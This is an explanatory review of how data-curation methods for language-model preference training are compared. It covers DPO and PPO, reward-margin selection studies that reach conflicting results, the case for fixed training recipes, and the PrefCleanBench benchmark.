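# Fair and Reproducible Comparison of Data-Curation Methods for Language Model Alignment

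## Preference data, alignment training and the parts of a comparison

Data curation for language model alignment means choosing, correcting or discarding the examples that teach a model to follow instructions and to answer as people would like. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage. Alignment training comes afterwards and uses far fewer examples. Some are good answers for the model to imitate, and others are pairs of answers with a label marking the better one. These datasets contain wrong labels, near-duplicates and prompts that teach the model very little, and researchers have published many procedures for improving them. A data-curation method is any such procedure, whether it removes, relabels, selects or mixes training examples.

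To show that a data-curation method works, researchers usually train one model on the curated data and another on different data, then compare the two models' answers. But the outcome depends on much besides the data. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier comparisons of preference datasets for using different model architectures and training settings, which left it unclear which datasets offered a real benefit.

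### A preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair from Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset in which crowd workers talked to a model and picked the better of two replies. A user asks for date ideas, and the assistant mentions Scrabble and poker. The user likes the idea of board games and asks for other suggestions. In the chosen response, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to help design a custom one. In the rejected response, it suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a long walk or cooking together.

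The label is almost certainly wrong, since only the rejected response answers the question. Many other pairs have no clear right answer. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Labels can also come from models. In UltraFeedback, another common dataset, GPT-4 scored the responses.

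### From pairs to a trained model

InstructGPT's training had three stages, and most later work keeps some version of them. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model sees a prompt and a good response, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that response, given everything before it. SFT can also use preference data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) run SFT on the chosen responses before any preference training, so in their pipeline a changed label also changes the text that the model learns to imitate.

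The next stage fits a reward model, which gives a response y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. To connect scores with human choices, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r(x, chosen)) / (exp(r(x, chosen)) + exp(r(x, rejected))) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

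Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises −log of this probability over all the pairs, so it pushes the scores apart in the direction of the labels, even when the labels are wrong. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Comparing raw scores from different reward models therefore has little meaning.

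In the last stage, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model on its own outputs. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text that it was trained on, and a model free to wander would find strange responses with high scores. Under PPO the preference pairs reach the final model only through the reward model.

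Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: for any reward function, the model that maximises PPO's objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the pairs and the two models:

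DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)) )

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of a response.

In both algorithms, β sets the strength of the pull towards the starting model. For example, suppose DPO training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 1 and the loss is 0.31, so training still pushes the log-probabilities further apart fairly strongly. With β = 0.5, the implicit rewards differ by 5 and the loss is already below 0.01, so training pushes them much less and the model stays closer to where it began.

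Rafailov and colleagues show that in DPO each pair's influence on an update is proportional to σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every pair has a weight of one half. Later, the weight falls for pairs that the model ranks as labelled and rises for pairs that it ranks the opposite way. If the model learns something sensible from most of the data, a mislabelled pair is likely to end up among the heavily weighted ones.

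### Two meanings of "optimiser"

The literature uses "optimizer" for both alignment algorithms and gradient optimisers. Alignment algorithms, such as DPO and PPO, use preference data to change a model. Yeh and Li mean DPO and its relatives when they write of results that vary across "optimizers". Gradient optimisers, such as AdamW, Adam and RMSprop, are numerical rules that convert each gradient into a change in the model's weights. Li (2026) uses the word in this sense in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which fixes the "optimizer" as AdamW and varies the loss function. The choice of gradient optimiser is part of the training recipe, along with the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the data), the batch size, the sequence length and β.

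The choice of optimizer is separate from the choice of alignment method. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO with RMSprop, using defaults of 10⁻⁶ for the learning rate and 0.1 for β. Li used the same values for DPO but trained with AdamW. Reporting only "DPO, β = 0.1" therefore doesn't distinguish the two set-ups.

### What curation methods measure

The most direct way to check a label is to ask another language model. Yeh and Li, whose benchmark PrefCleanBench compares 13 cleaning methods, prompt GPT-4o to score both responses and treat the label as wrong if the rejected one scores higher. They randomise the order of the responses because an LLM judge can favour a response for its position. The check is still weak on close calls. Yeh and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked repeatedly about two subtly different responses, may pick each about half the time.

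A reward model can do the same work more cheaply. The usual measure is the reward margin,

r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected),

which some papers call the reward gap or preference strength. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic-HH pairs in different random orders and averaged their margins. A pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies it had a mean margin of 9.16. A pair of near-identical clarifying questions about a running routine came out at 0.0027. About a quarter of all pairs fell below zero.

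This is somewhat circular, because the reward models were trained on the labels they are used to check. A negative margin shows that a pair's label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data, so a mistake that most annotators share would go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues also checked the labels against GPT-4's judgments on held-out data. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. To the extent that GPT-4 can be trusted, the margin reflects more than the quirks of the ten reward models.

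The margin can also be computed without a separate reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) computes it from DPO's implicit reward, using an already aligned model and its reference model. It then keeps the pairs with small margins, on the view that difficult pairs are the useful ones. Defining a selection method therefore requires stating both the score and which end of the ranking the method keeps.

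Voting by several reward models avoids the problem of incomparable scales because it uses only the direction of each model's score difference. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li use six publicly available reward models, trained on other data, and test two rules. One treats a label as suspect if all six models vote against it, and the other if more than half do.

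Several other families began as tools for SFT data, where there is one response per prompt and no label to check. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score measures how much a prompt helps a model to predict the response. Its common form is a ratio of perplexities, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) and Yeh and Li both use:

IFD(x, y) = ppl(y | x) / ppl(y)

Perplexity (ppl) is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a high value means the text is hard for the model to predict. An IFD above 1 means the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which suggests that the two do not match. A very low IFD means the model can already follow the instruction easily. Methods therefore tend to discard examples with an IFD above 1 and keep those with the highest scores below it. For preference data, Yeh and Li either apply the score to the chosen response or take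 the difference between the scores of the two responses.

The original definition, in *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), instead divides the average losses, without the exponential. The two versions agree on which examples exceed 1, but they can rank the rest in opposite orders. Suppose one response has a loss of 2.0 alone and 1.0 after its prompt, and another has 0.75 alone and 0.3 after its prompt. The first counts as harder by loss ratio (0.50 against 0.40), but the second does by perplexity ratio (0.37 against 0.64). Two papers can therefore both report "IFD selection" but keep different data.

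Tagging methods use only the prompt. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag each prompt with short descriptions of its intent, then merged synonyms and dropped rare tags until about 6,600 remained. They measure a dataset's complexity as the average number of tags per prompt, and its diversity as the share of all tags that it covers. Neither measure can detect a wrong label. Djuhera and colleagues combine prompt annotations (task type, difficulty, quality) with reward scores because they found that filtering on one signal was not enough.

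The last family of methods selects examples similar to a target. The researcher supplies a small query set, perhaps a few dozen examples of the skill the model should learn, and the method ranks the candidate pool (the uncurated dataset) by similarity to it. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. This version scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that of a query example, then cycles through the query examples, taking the best remaining match for each.

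The gradient version asks which examples would move the model in the right direction. A small training step on example z lowers the loss on target example z′ roughly in proportion to how well the step lines up with the gradient for z′. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turn this into a score:

influence(z, z′) = sum over epochs i of η_i × cos(∇loss(z′), Γ(z))

Here η_i is the average learning rate in epoch i, ∇loss(z′) is the gradient of the loss on the target, and Γ(z) is the step that the Adam optimiser would take on z. They use the cosine because short responses tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. They first train briefly on a random 5% of the pool to obtain the gradients. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the related problem of which preference pairs to select so that a DPO-style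 update provably improves the true evaluation objective.

Similarity methods have the easily overlooked advantage of using information about the test. In Ivison and colleagues' set-up, the query examples come from the same distribution as the test, while reward margins and tag counts are computed without any knowledge of it. A comparison between the two kinds of method is unfair unless the researcher decides beforehand whether to allow such knowledge.

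### Removing a pair or flipping its label

Once a method has flagged a pair, the researcher can remove it or flip its label, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Flipping makes sense only if the problem is the label, as it is in the board-game pair, which flipping fully corrects. It doesn't help with another pair in Yeh and colleagues' collection, where the user wants help robbing a neighbour's house and both responses go along with it. A model would learn nothing good from that pair in either order.

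Yeh and colleagues sorted unreliable pairs by cause. Among pairs on which their own annotators disagreed, 37% involved different thresholds for the same standard, 29% different standards, 28% subjective questions and 2% plain mislabelling. Mislabelling is probably more common in the dataset as a whole, because careful annotators tend to agree about plain mistakes, and this group contains only disagreements. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models trained on the lowest-margin pairs did worse than guessing, and that flipping those labels made them markedly better. However, they tested reward-model accuracy, which is only an indirect measure of a finished chat model's quality. They also tried a milder treatment, label smoothing, which keeps the pair and its label but trains the model to be less certain of the label.

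The two treatments also produce datasets of different sizes. Flipping keeps every pair, while removing a quarter of 60,000 pairs leaves 45,000, so one epoch at a batch size of 64 takes about 703 updates instead of 938. Any difference in the result therefore mixes the effect of better data with the effect of less training.

### The parts of a final score

All of this can go into one expression. The number at the end of an experiment is

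score = E( Train( M, C(P); A, T, s ) )

P is the candidate pool, C is the curation method, and C(P) is the dataset that the method produces. M is the base model, from which alignment training starts. A is the alignment algorithm, T is the training recipe, and s is the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the examples. E is the evaluation, which consists of the test prompts, the judge and the method for turning judgements into a number. A fair comparison of two curation methods changes C and accounts for the other six components.

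The parts overlap more than the notation suggests. An IFD score depends on the model that computes it, and an influence score depends on the gradient optimiser, so C can include part of M or T. When researchers move a method to a new base model, they must either reuse the old selection or run the method again, and these are different experiments. Xia and colleagues found that data selected with a small model also worked well for larger ones. This is encouraging for reuse, but it concerns only SFT data and one method.

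The parts can also interact. Suppose researchers train two base models on data from method A and on data from method B, keep everything else the same, and obtain these invented scores:

| | Base model 1 | Base model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 62 | 54 | 58 |
| Method B | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| A minus B | +6 | −4 | +1 |

The main effect of the curation method is its effect averaged over the base models, here 1 point in favour of A. An interaction is present when the effect of one part depends on the level of another. Here the interaction is the difference between the two differences, 6 − (−4) = 10 points, which is much larger than the main effect. A paper would report a clear win for A if it used only base model 1 and for B if it used only base model 2, and either result would be correct for the experiment that produced it. Without an interaction, A would lead by the same amount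 on both models, so testing either one would give the same result.

An interaction does not always reverse the order. If A led by 6 points on one model and by 2 on the other, the interaction would be 4 points, but A would still be the better choice for both. The interaction is damaging when the order does reverse, because the average then describes neither model. The same reasoning applies to any two parts of the expression, including the method and the training recipe, and researchers disagree about what fairness requires for that pair.

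Training on every dataset with the same fixed T shows which data is better under that recipe. Searching for a good T for each dataset and comparing the best scores shows which data is better when each has a well-tuned recipe. Comparing the method with random sampling, with the same total resources for selection and training, shows whether the curated data is worth the resources it requires. A method that removes a quarter of the pairs might lose under a one-epoch recipe, win once its developers train for longer, and still do worse than random sampling given the same total resources.

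## Why published results conflict: choosing pairs by reward margin

Researchers disagree about whether DPO should train on preference pairs with large or small reward margins. Pairs with large margins are more likely to be labelled correctly, while pairs with small margins may be more informative or may just be mislabelled. Two papers each kept 10% of UltraFeedback, one favouring the largest margins and the other the smallest, and both reported better results than with a random 10%.

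### Studies that keep large margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, model each label as the true margin plus a random error. Errors make the labels less informative, so a reward model fitted to them has weights closer to zero than the true ones. If the labels were coin flips, the best weights would be zero. Choosing pairs with large observed margins counteracts this, because an error is unlikely to have reversed the order of the two responses and the errors in these pairs tend to point the same way as the label. This is a reason to prefer large margins when labels are noisy, but it doesn't show how large they should be.

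Their method, BeeS, combines two margins. The external margin comes from Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The implicit margin comes from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the pool. BeeS turns each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, with zero for any margin of −2 or less, and combines the two probabilities p₁ and p₂:

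P(label is right) = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Two scores of 0.9 combine to 0.99, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, and scores of 0.9 and 0 combine to 0. A low score from either source therefore moves a pair well down the ranking.

Deng and colleagues first trained a 3B Llama model on 2,000 pairs from each method, with GPT-4 as the judge. On UltraFeedback, BeeS reached a win rate of 91.7%, against 82.9% for random pairs and 81.0% for the whole pool. When they selected pairs by implicit margin alone, the largest margins gave 89.8%, margins near zero 77.1% and the lowest margins 37.0%. On a pool of Reddit summaries, however, the largest implicit margins gave 30.8%, compared with 46.5% for random pairs and 83.3% for BeeS.

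They then trained Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares the model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. With only one run per configuration, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers, was 19.5% for BeeS, 12.3% for random pairs and 17.3% for the full pool.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe their rule in terms of difficulty, but it also favours large margins. They split the pool in half, run DPO on each half and measure each model's loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair. Selective DPO, their method, then keeps the 50% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest average loss. The DPO loss is −log σ(implicit margin), so pairs with a low loss have a large implicit margin.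 For example, a margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13.

Selective DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues took the baseline DPO figures from an earlier paper, so the runs may differ in more than their data. However, in their own runs with a shared recipe, dropping the difficult pairs also raised the ArmoRM reward-model scores of all four base models on both pools.

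They argue that difficult pairs hurt because they exceed the model's capacity, not because their labels are wrong. To test this, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and saw no improvement. This is a weak test. If 10 of every 100 labels are wrong and all 10 are among the hardest 40, flipping all 40 corrects 10 labels and makes 30 wrong. They also ran a better test, flipping only the labels that disagreed with ArmoRM's scores, which added just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama.

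The capacity argument also implies that larger models can use more of the pool. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3B Qwen model to 81% for a 14B one. Results from Deng and colleagues also fit this pattern. BeeS beat the full pool by 6.5 length-controlled points on a 7B Qwen model but by only 0.2 on the 14B version.

### A study that keeps the smallest margins

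*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* favors pairs with small implicit margins because DPO gives them more weight in its updates, so they should teach the model more. A pair's weight is 0.5 when its margin is zero and 0.12 when its margin is 2. But the weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, reaching 0.88 at −2, where the label is more likely to be wrong. The paper limits its argument to margins of zero or more, yet its method ranks pairs by signed margin and so selects the most negative ones first.

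The argument also depends on which model computes the margin. The method computes margins with an aligned Llama-3 model and then trains a different model. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the model being trained starts with the same weight on every pair, whatever margin another model assigns to that pair.

The experiments kept the lowest 10% of pairs in each of four pools and used them to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4o was the judge. On every pool, the length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with random selection. On UltraFeedback it was 18.4%, against 17.5% for random pairs and 18.4% for the full set. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of these gains is convincing on its own. The consistent gains across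 all four pools are better evidence, though the effect is still small.

One of the paper's follow-up tests suggests a problem with the pairs that have the very lowest margins. On SHP, a pool of 385,000 human-labelled pairs, reward models trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins picked the better response in 70.6% of test pairs, but those trained on the lowest 5% did so in only 62.8%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs, and reward models trained on about 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback reached 73.3%. Wrong labels concentrated among the lowest-margin pairs would produce such a drop.

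### How implicit and external margins disagree

An external margin compares the quality of two responses as a reward model scores it. An implicit margin compares how far DPO training has moved the probabilities of the two responses in one particular model. These can be very different, as in this invented example with β = 0.1:

| | External scores (chosen, rejected) | External margin | Change in log-probability (chosen, rejected) | Implicit margin |
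|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 9.0, 3.0 | 6.0 | +2, +1 | 0.1 |
| Pair 2 | 5.0, 4.5 | 0.5 | +15, −5 | 2.0 |

The external margin ranks pair 1 first, while the implicit margin ranks pair 2 first. Pair 1 might contrast a correct answer with a wrong one on a subject that the DPO data barely covered, so training hardly changed the probability of either answer. Pair 2 might contain two equally good answers, one of them in a style that the DPO data consistently favoured.

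Length can widen the disagreement, because the change in a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, the total rises by 5 for a 100-token response and by 30 for a 600-token response.

On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit and external reward margins. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. Implicit margins from 1B and 3B Llama models agreed closely, which suggests that a small model might be able to select pairs for a larger related model using less compute. But Gao and colleagues found that a 7B model gained less from a 3B model's ranking than from its own.

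### Studies that build pairs to order

Researchers who generate their own responses can set the margin directly. Usually the model writes about five responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses to as many as 200 and found that pairing the highest with the lowest stopped helping and often made the model worse.

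They then took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores and picked responses at seven positions: the minimum, μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ, μ + 2σ and the maximum. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 models in total. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the best-and-worst rule did, while pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%. The lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.7σ below the mean on average, so the preferred margin is large but not the largest available.

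A margin can be large because the chosen response is excellent or because the rejected one is terrible. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested these cases separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They gathered five responses of different quality for each prompt, scored them with a 27B reward model and trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaging three runs per result. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response raised the length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was rejected.

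In a further test, better chosen responses at a similar margin added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the margin by swapping only the rejected responses added 0.8 to 1.4. Pan and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen than the rejected, that is, if π_w/π_l is above 1. Making bad responses worse has little effect on this ratio for good responses. But some contrast is necessary, because if the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the data provides no training signal for DPO.

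Another possible explanation for the success of large margins is that selecting for them also selects for good chosen responses. If the scores of the two responses are independent and have equal variance, the margin has a correlation of 0.71 with the chosen response's score. We therefore can't tell from an experiment that compares only margins whether the larger margins or the better chosen responses helped.

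### The set-ups compared

The five studies differ in almost every component of the experiment.

| | Deng and colleagues | *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* | Gao and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Could it explain the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs favoured | Large combined margin | Lowest signed implicit margin | Large implicit margin | μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ | Best chosen response | |
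| Source of the margin | 8B reward model and 3B DPO model | Separate Llama-3 DPO model | Six DPO models trained on halves of the pool | ArmoRM | 27B reward model | Yes: the rankings can differ greatly |
| Candidate pool | UltraFeedback, Anthropic-HH, Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback, SHP, Skywork, RLHFlow | UltraFeedback, Argilla 7k | Model's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts | UltraFeedback, Open Assistant 2 | Yes: label noise varies, but UltraFeedback is shared |
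| Data kept | 2,000 pairs, or 10% | 10% | 50% of UltraFeedback | One pair per prompt | One pair per prompt | Yes: a small subset can be mostly extremes |
| Base models | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and 14B | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B, Llama 8B, Gemma 9B | Llama 8B, Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Partly: sizes overlap, earlier training differs |
| Updates per epoch | A tenth of the full set's, or fewer | A tenth of the full set's | Half of the full set's | Equal across pairings | Equal when only the rejected response changes | Yes, for comparisons with the full set |
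| Evaluation | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | AlpacaEval 2 and two other chat tests; ArmoRM in development | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2 and four ability tests | For the size of gains more than their direction |
| Length-controlled gain | +7.2 over random, +2.2 over full set (Llama-3-8B) | +0.9 over random, none over full set (UltraFeedback) | +6.7 to +12.0 over published DPO | About +3 over best-and-worst | +7.1 to +8.7 for chosen quality, +0.8 to +1.4 for margin | |

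Label noise explains the main dispute better than model size does, since both sides trained 8B models. A pair can have a low margin because its responses differ only subtly or because it is mislabelled, and the proportion of each kind depends on the pool and the scorer. Gao and colleagues found that difficult pairs hurt performance more on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla dataset.

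The evaluations also differ too much to compare scores across papers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, before any DPO, has a length-controlled win rate of 2.6% in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* and 12.7% in Pan and colleagues' paper. That 10-point difference is larger than most of the disputed gains.

Training settings can change the results from the same kind of data. Deng and colleagues normally used β = 0.1 and two epochs. When they lowered β to 0.01 for 6,000 large-margin pairs, the models sometimes wrote garbled text and lost more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch avoided the problem. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.01 successfully, training for one epoch on half of the pool.

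### When a larger margin means less data

The margin threshold also controls how much data is left, as Tsai and colleagues show in their study of Direct Nash Optimization. This method seeks a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons with any other model's. Its practical version runs DPO in rounds. In each round, the model writes five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o rates these and one of its own responses from 0 to 6. Each pair combines a highly rated response with one that scores lower by at least a set margin.

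Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five different minimum margins. The table adds the number of updates that one pass over the pairs takes at their batch size of 32:

| Minimum margin | Pairs selected | Mean rating (chosen, rejected) | Updates in one pass | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78, 3.70 | 4,649 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81, 3.39 | 1,731 | 37.7% |
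| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79, 2.01 | 779 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82, 1.42 | 424 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97, 0.92 | 57 | 38.1% |

The win rate barely moves, although the strictest setting discards almost 99% of the pairs. Perhaps the margin makes little difference and most of the pairs are redundant. Or clearer pairs may help about as much as losing data and updates hurts. The sweep doesn't show which explanation is right, because quality and quantity changed together. Training on a random 1,815 pairs from the first row would have helped to separate them.

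The flat result fits Pan and colleagues' view, since the chosen responses have nearly the same average rating in every row and only the rejected ones get much worse. But Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, capped training at 2,000 updates per round, and used GPT-4o as both rater and final judge. Their main ablation pipeline, also with a minimum margin of 2, scored 43.9%, 6.2 points above the matching run in this sweep. That gap is larger than the spread across all five margins, and single runs cannot show how much of it comes from implementation differences and how much from chance.

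### Which claims contradict one another

Deng and colleagues agree with Gao and colleagues that pairs with low implicit margins do harm. Xiao and colleagues' advice to avoid the most extreme rejected responses is compatible with both, because BeeS doesn't score a pair any higher once its margin passes the upper cut-off. Pan and colleagues' emphasis on good chosen responses is also compatible with BeeS, which may work partly by selecting pairs that contain them.

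Two studies directly contradict each other on the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest implicit margins. Deng and colleagues found that training on these pairs gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 82.9% for random data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* found them slightly better than random data. The studies used different scorers, base models and subset sizes, but such different results are hard to attribute to chance. Deng and colleagues' larger comparison, with 6,000 pairs, does not resolve the conflict, because its "Low-Gap" baseline selects pairs with similar IFD scores, not low implicit margins.

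Xiao and colleagues' results also conflict with Pan and colleagues' claim that the margin matters little once the chosen response is fixed. Xiao and colleagues gained 13.5 points by keeping the chosen response at μ + 2σ and moving the rejected one from μ + σ to μ − 2σ. A likely reason for the conflict is that the responses came from different sources. Pan and colleagues drew many of theirs from other models, so Tulu could learn something new from a good chosen response alone. Xiao and colleagues used the model's own responses, so learning probably depended more on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

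A fairly small experiment could settle the dispute over low margins. Researchers would train Tulu 3 8B SFT on subsets of UltraFeedback, ranking the pairs by implicit margin once with Deng and colleagues' 3B scorer and once with the Llama-3 scorer from *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection*. The 6,000 lowest and 6,000 highest pairs from each ranking, plus one random set of 6,000, would make five datasets. With three seeds each, this would take 15 training runs of equal length, all using the same recipe and evaluated by the same judge.

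If the lowest-margin pairs perform worse than random data under both scorers, the advice to keep them fails on this pool. If they perform better only under the Llama-3 scorer, the two papers used the same name for different selections of data. If they perform better under both, something else in Deng and colleagues' set-up must have caused the collapse, such as the 3B base model or the smaller subset. An external reward model could also estimate how many labels in each low-margin set are wrong, without any further training.

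Resolving the conflict over chosen responses would require four more datasets built on the same prompts. The chosen responses would come from either the model itself or a stronger one, and the rejected responses would be either slightly or much worse. If the margin matters only for the model's own responses, both papers' conclusions are correct for the data they used.

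## The case for one fixed training recipe

The studies of reward margins differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused their results to conflict. One remedy is to vary only the curation method and keep everything else the same, including the training recipe. If two models then differ in quality, the cause must be the data or the random seed, and repeated runs can rule out the seed.

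A fixed recipe also gives every method the same amount of tuning. Suppose two methods produce equally good datasets, and scores vary randomly from run to run. A researcher tries 20 learning rates for the new method and two for its rival, none of which makes a real difference. On average, the best score will be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean for the new method and 0.6 for the rival, so the new method will usually win just because it had more attempts. With one recipe for everyone, this can't happen. Later researchers can also add a method without retraining the models for earlier ones.

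The fixed recipe only has to produce the same ranking of datasets as other sensible recipes would, even if it isn't the best one for any particular dataset. The whole case for a fixed recipe depends on this condition, which researchers can test.

### DataComp and DataComp-LM

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a contest in choosing training data, whereas most machine learning contests give everyone the same dataset and compare algorithms. Entrants choose a training set from a pool of up to 12.8 billion captioned images, and the organisers' code trains a standard model on it and tests the model on 38 tasks. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built an equivalent, *DataComp-LM*, for the text that language models learn from before alignment, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens and 53 tests. They complained that researchers often compared datasets using different architectures, settings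 or amounts of compute, so a better result might not be due to the data at all.

Both teams checked whether a different recipe would change the ranking. Li and colleagues trained models on three text datasets under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps a model's weights small). The datasets ranked in the same order on the main score under all five combinations. Gadre and colleagues varied the number of training steps and the batch size, which also had little effect on the order.

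The size of the gaps was less stable. In the five-recipe test, the second-placed dataset led the third by 0.7 to 3.3 points, depending on the recipe. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a quality filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, by 3.8 points under one recipe and by 12.8 under another with a higher learning rate. That 9-point difference is an interaction between data and settings, although Li and colleagues describe the benefits of improving each as orthogonal. Testing under either recipe alone would have shown that the filter helped, but the estimate of how much would have depended heavily on which recipe was used.

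These results support the fixed recipe for models trained from scratch on datasets that differ by several points. Preference data often makes smaller differences to a model that is already capable, and these are easier to reverse. Djuhera and colleagues offer some reassurance. They held all training parameters constant while comparing five preference datasets, and the top three were the same, in the same order, for a Llama model and a Qwen model. But they compared whole datasets from different sources, whereas a test of curation methods has to start from a common pool.

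### How PrefCleanBench works

PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, is such a test. They applied 13 cleaning methods to each of four preference datasets, trained a model on each cleaned dataset, and compared it with a model trained on the original.

The largest dataset is Anthropic-HH, with 160,800 training pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF has 72,996 pairs about harmful requests, labelled by people and AI together. UltraFeedback has 54,825 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has 8,677 with human labels.

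Eight of the methods look for wrong labels and either remove the flagged pairs or flip their labels. They flag pairs in one of four ways, using GPT-4o's scores, reward margins averaged over eight reward models trained on the same dataset, a unanimous vote of the committee of six public reward models, or a majority vote of that committee.

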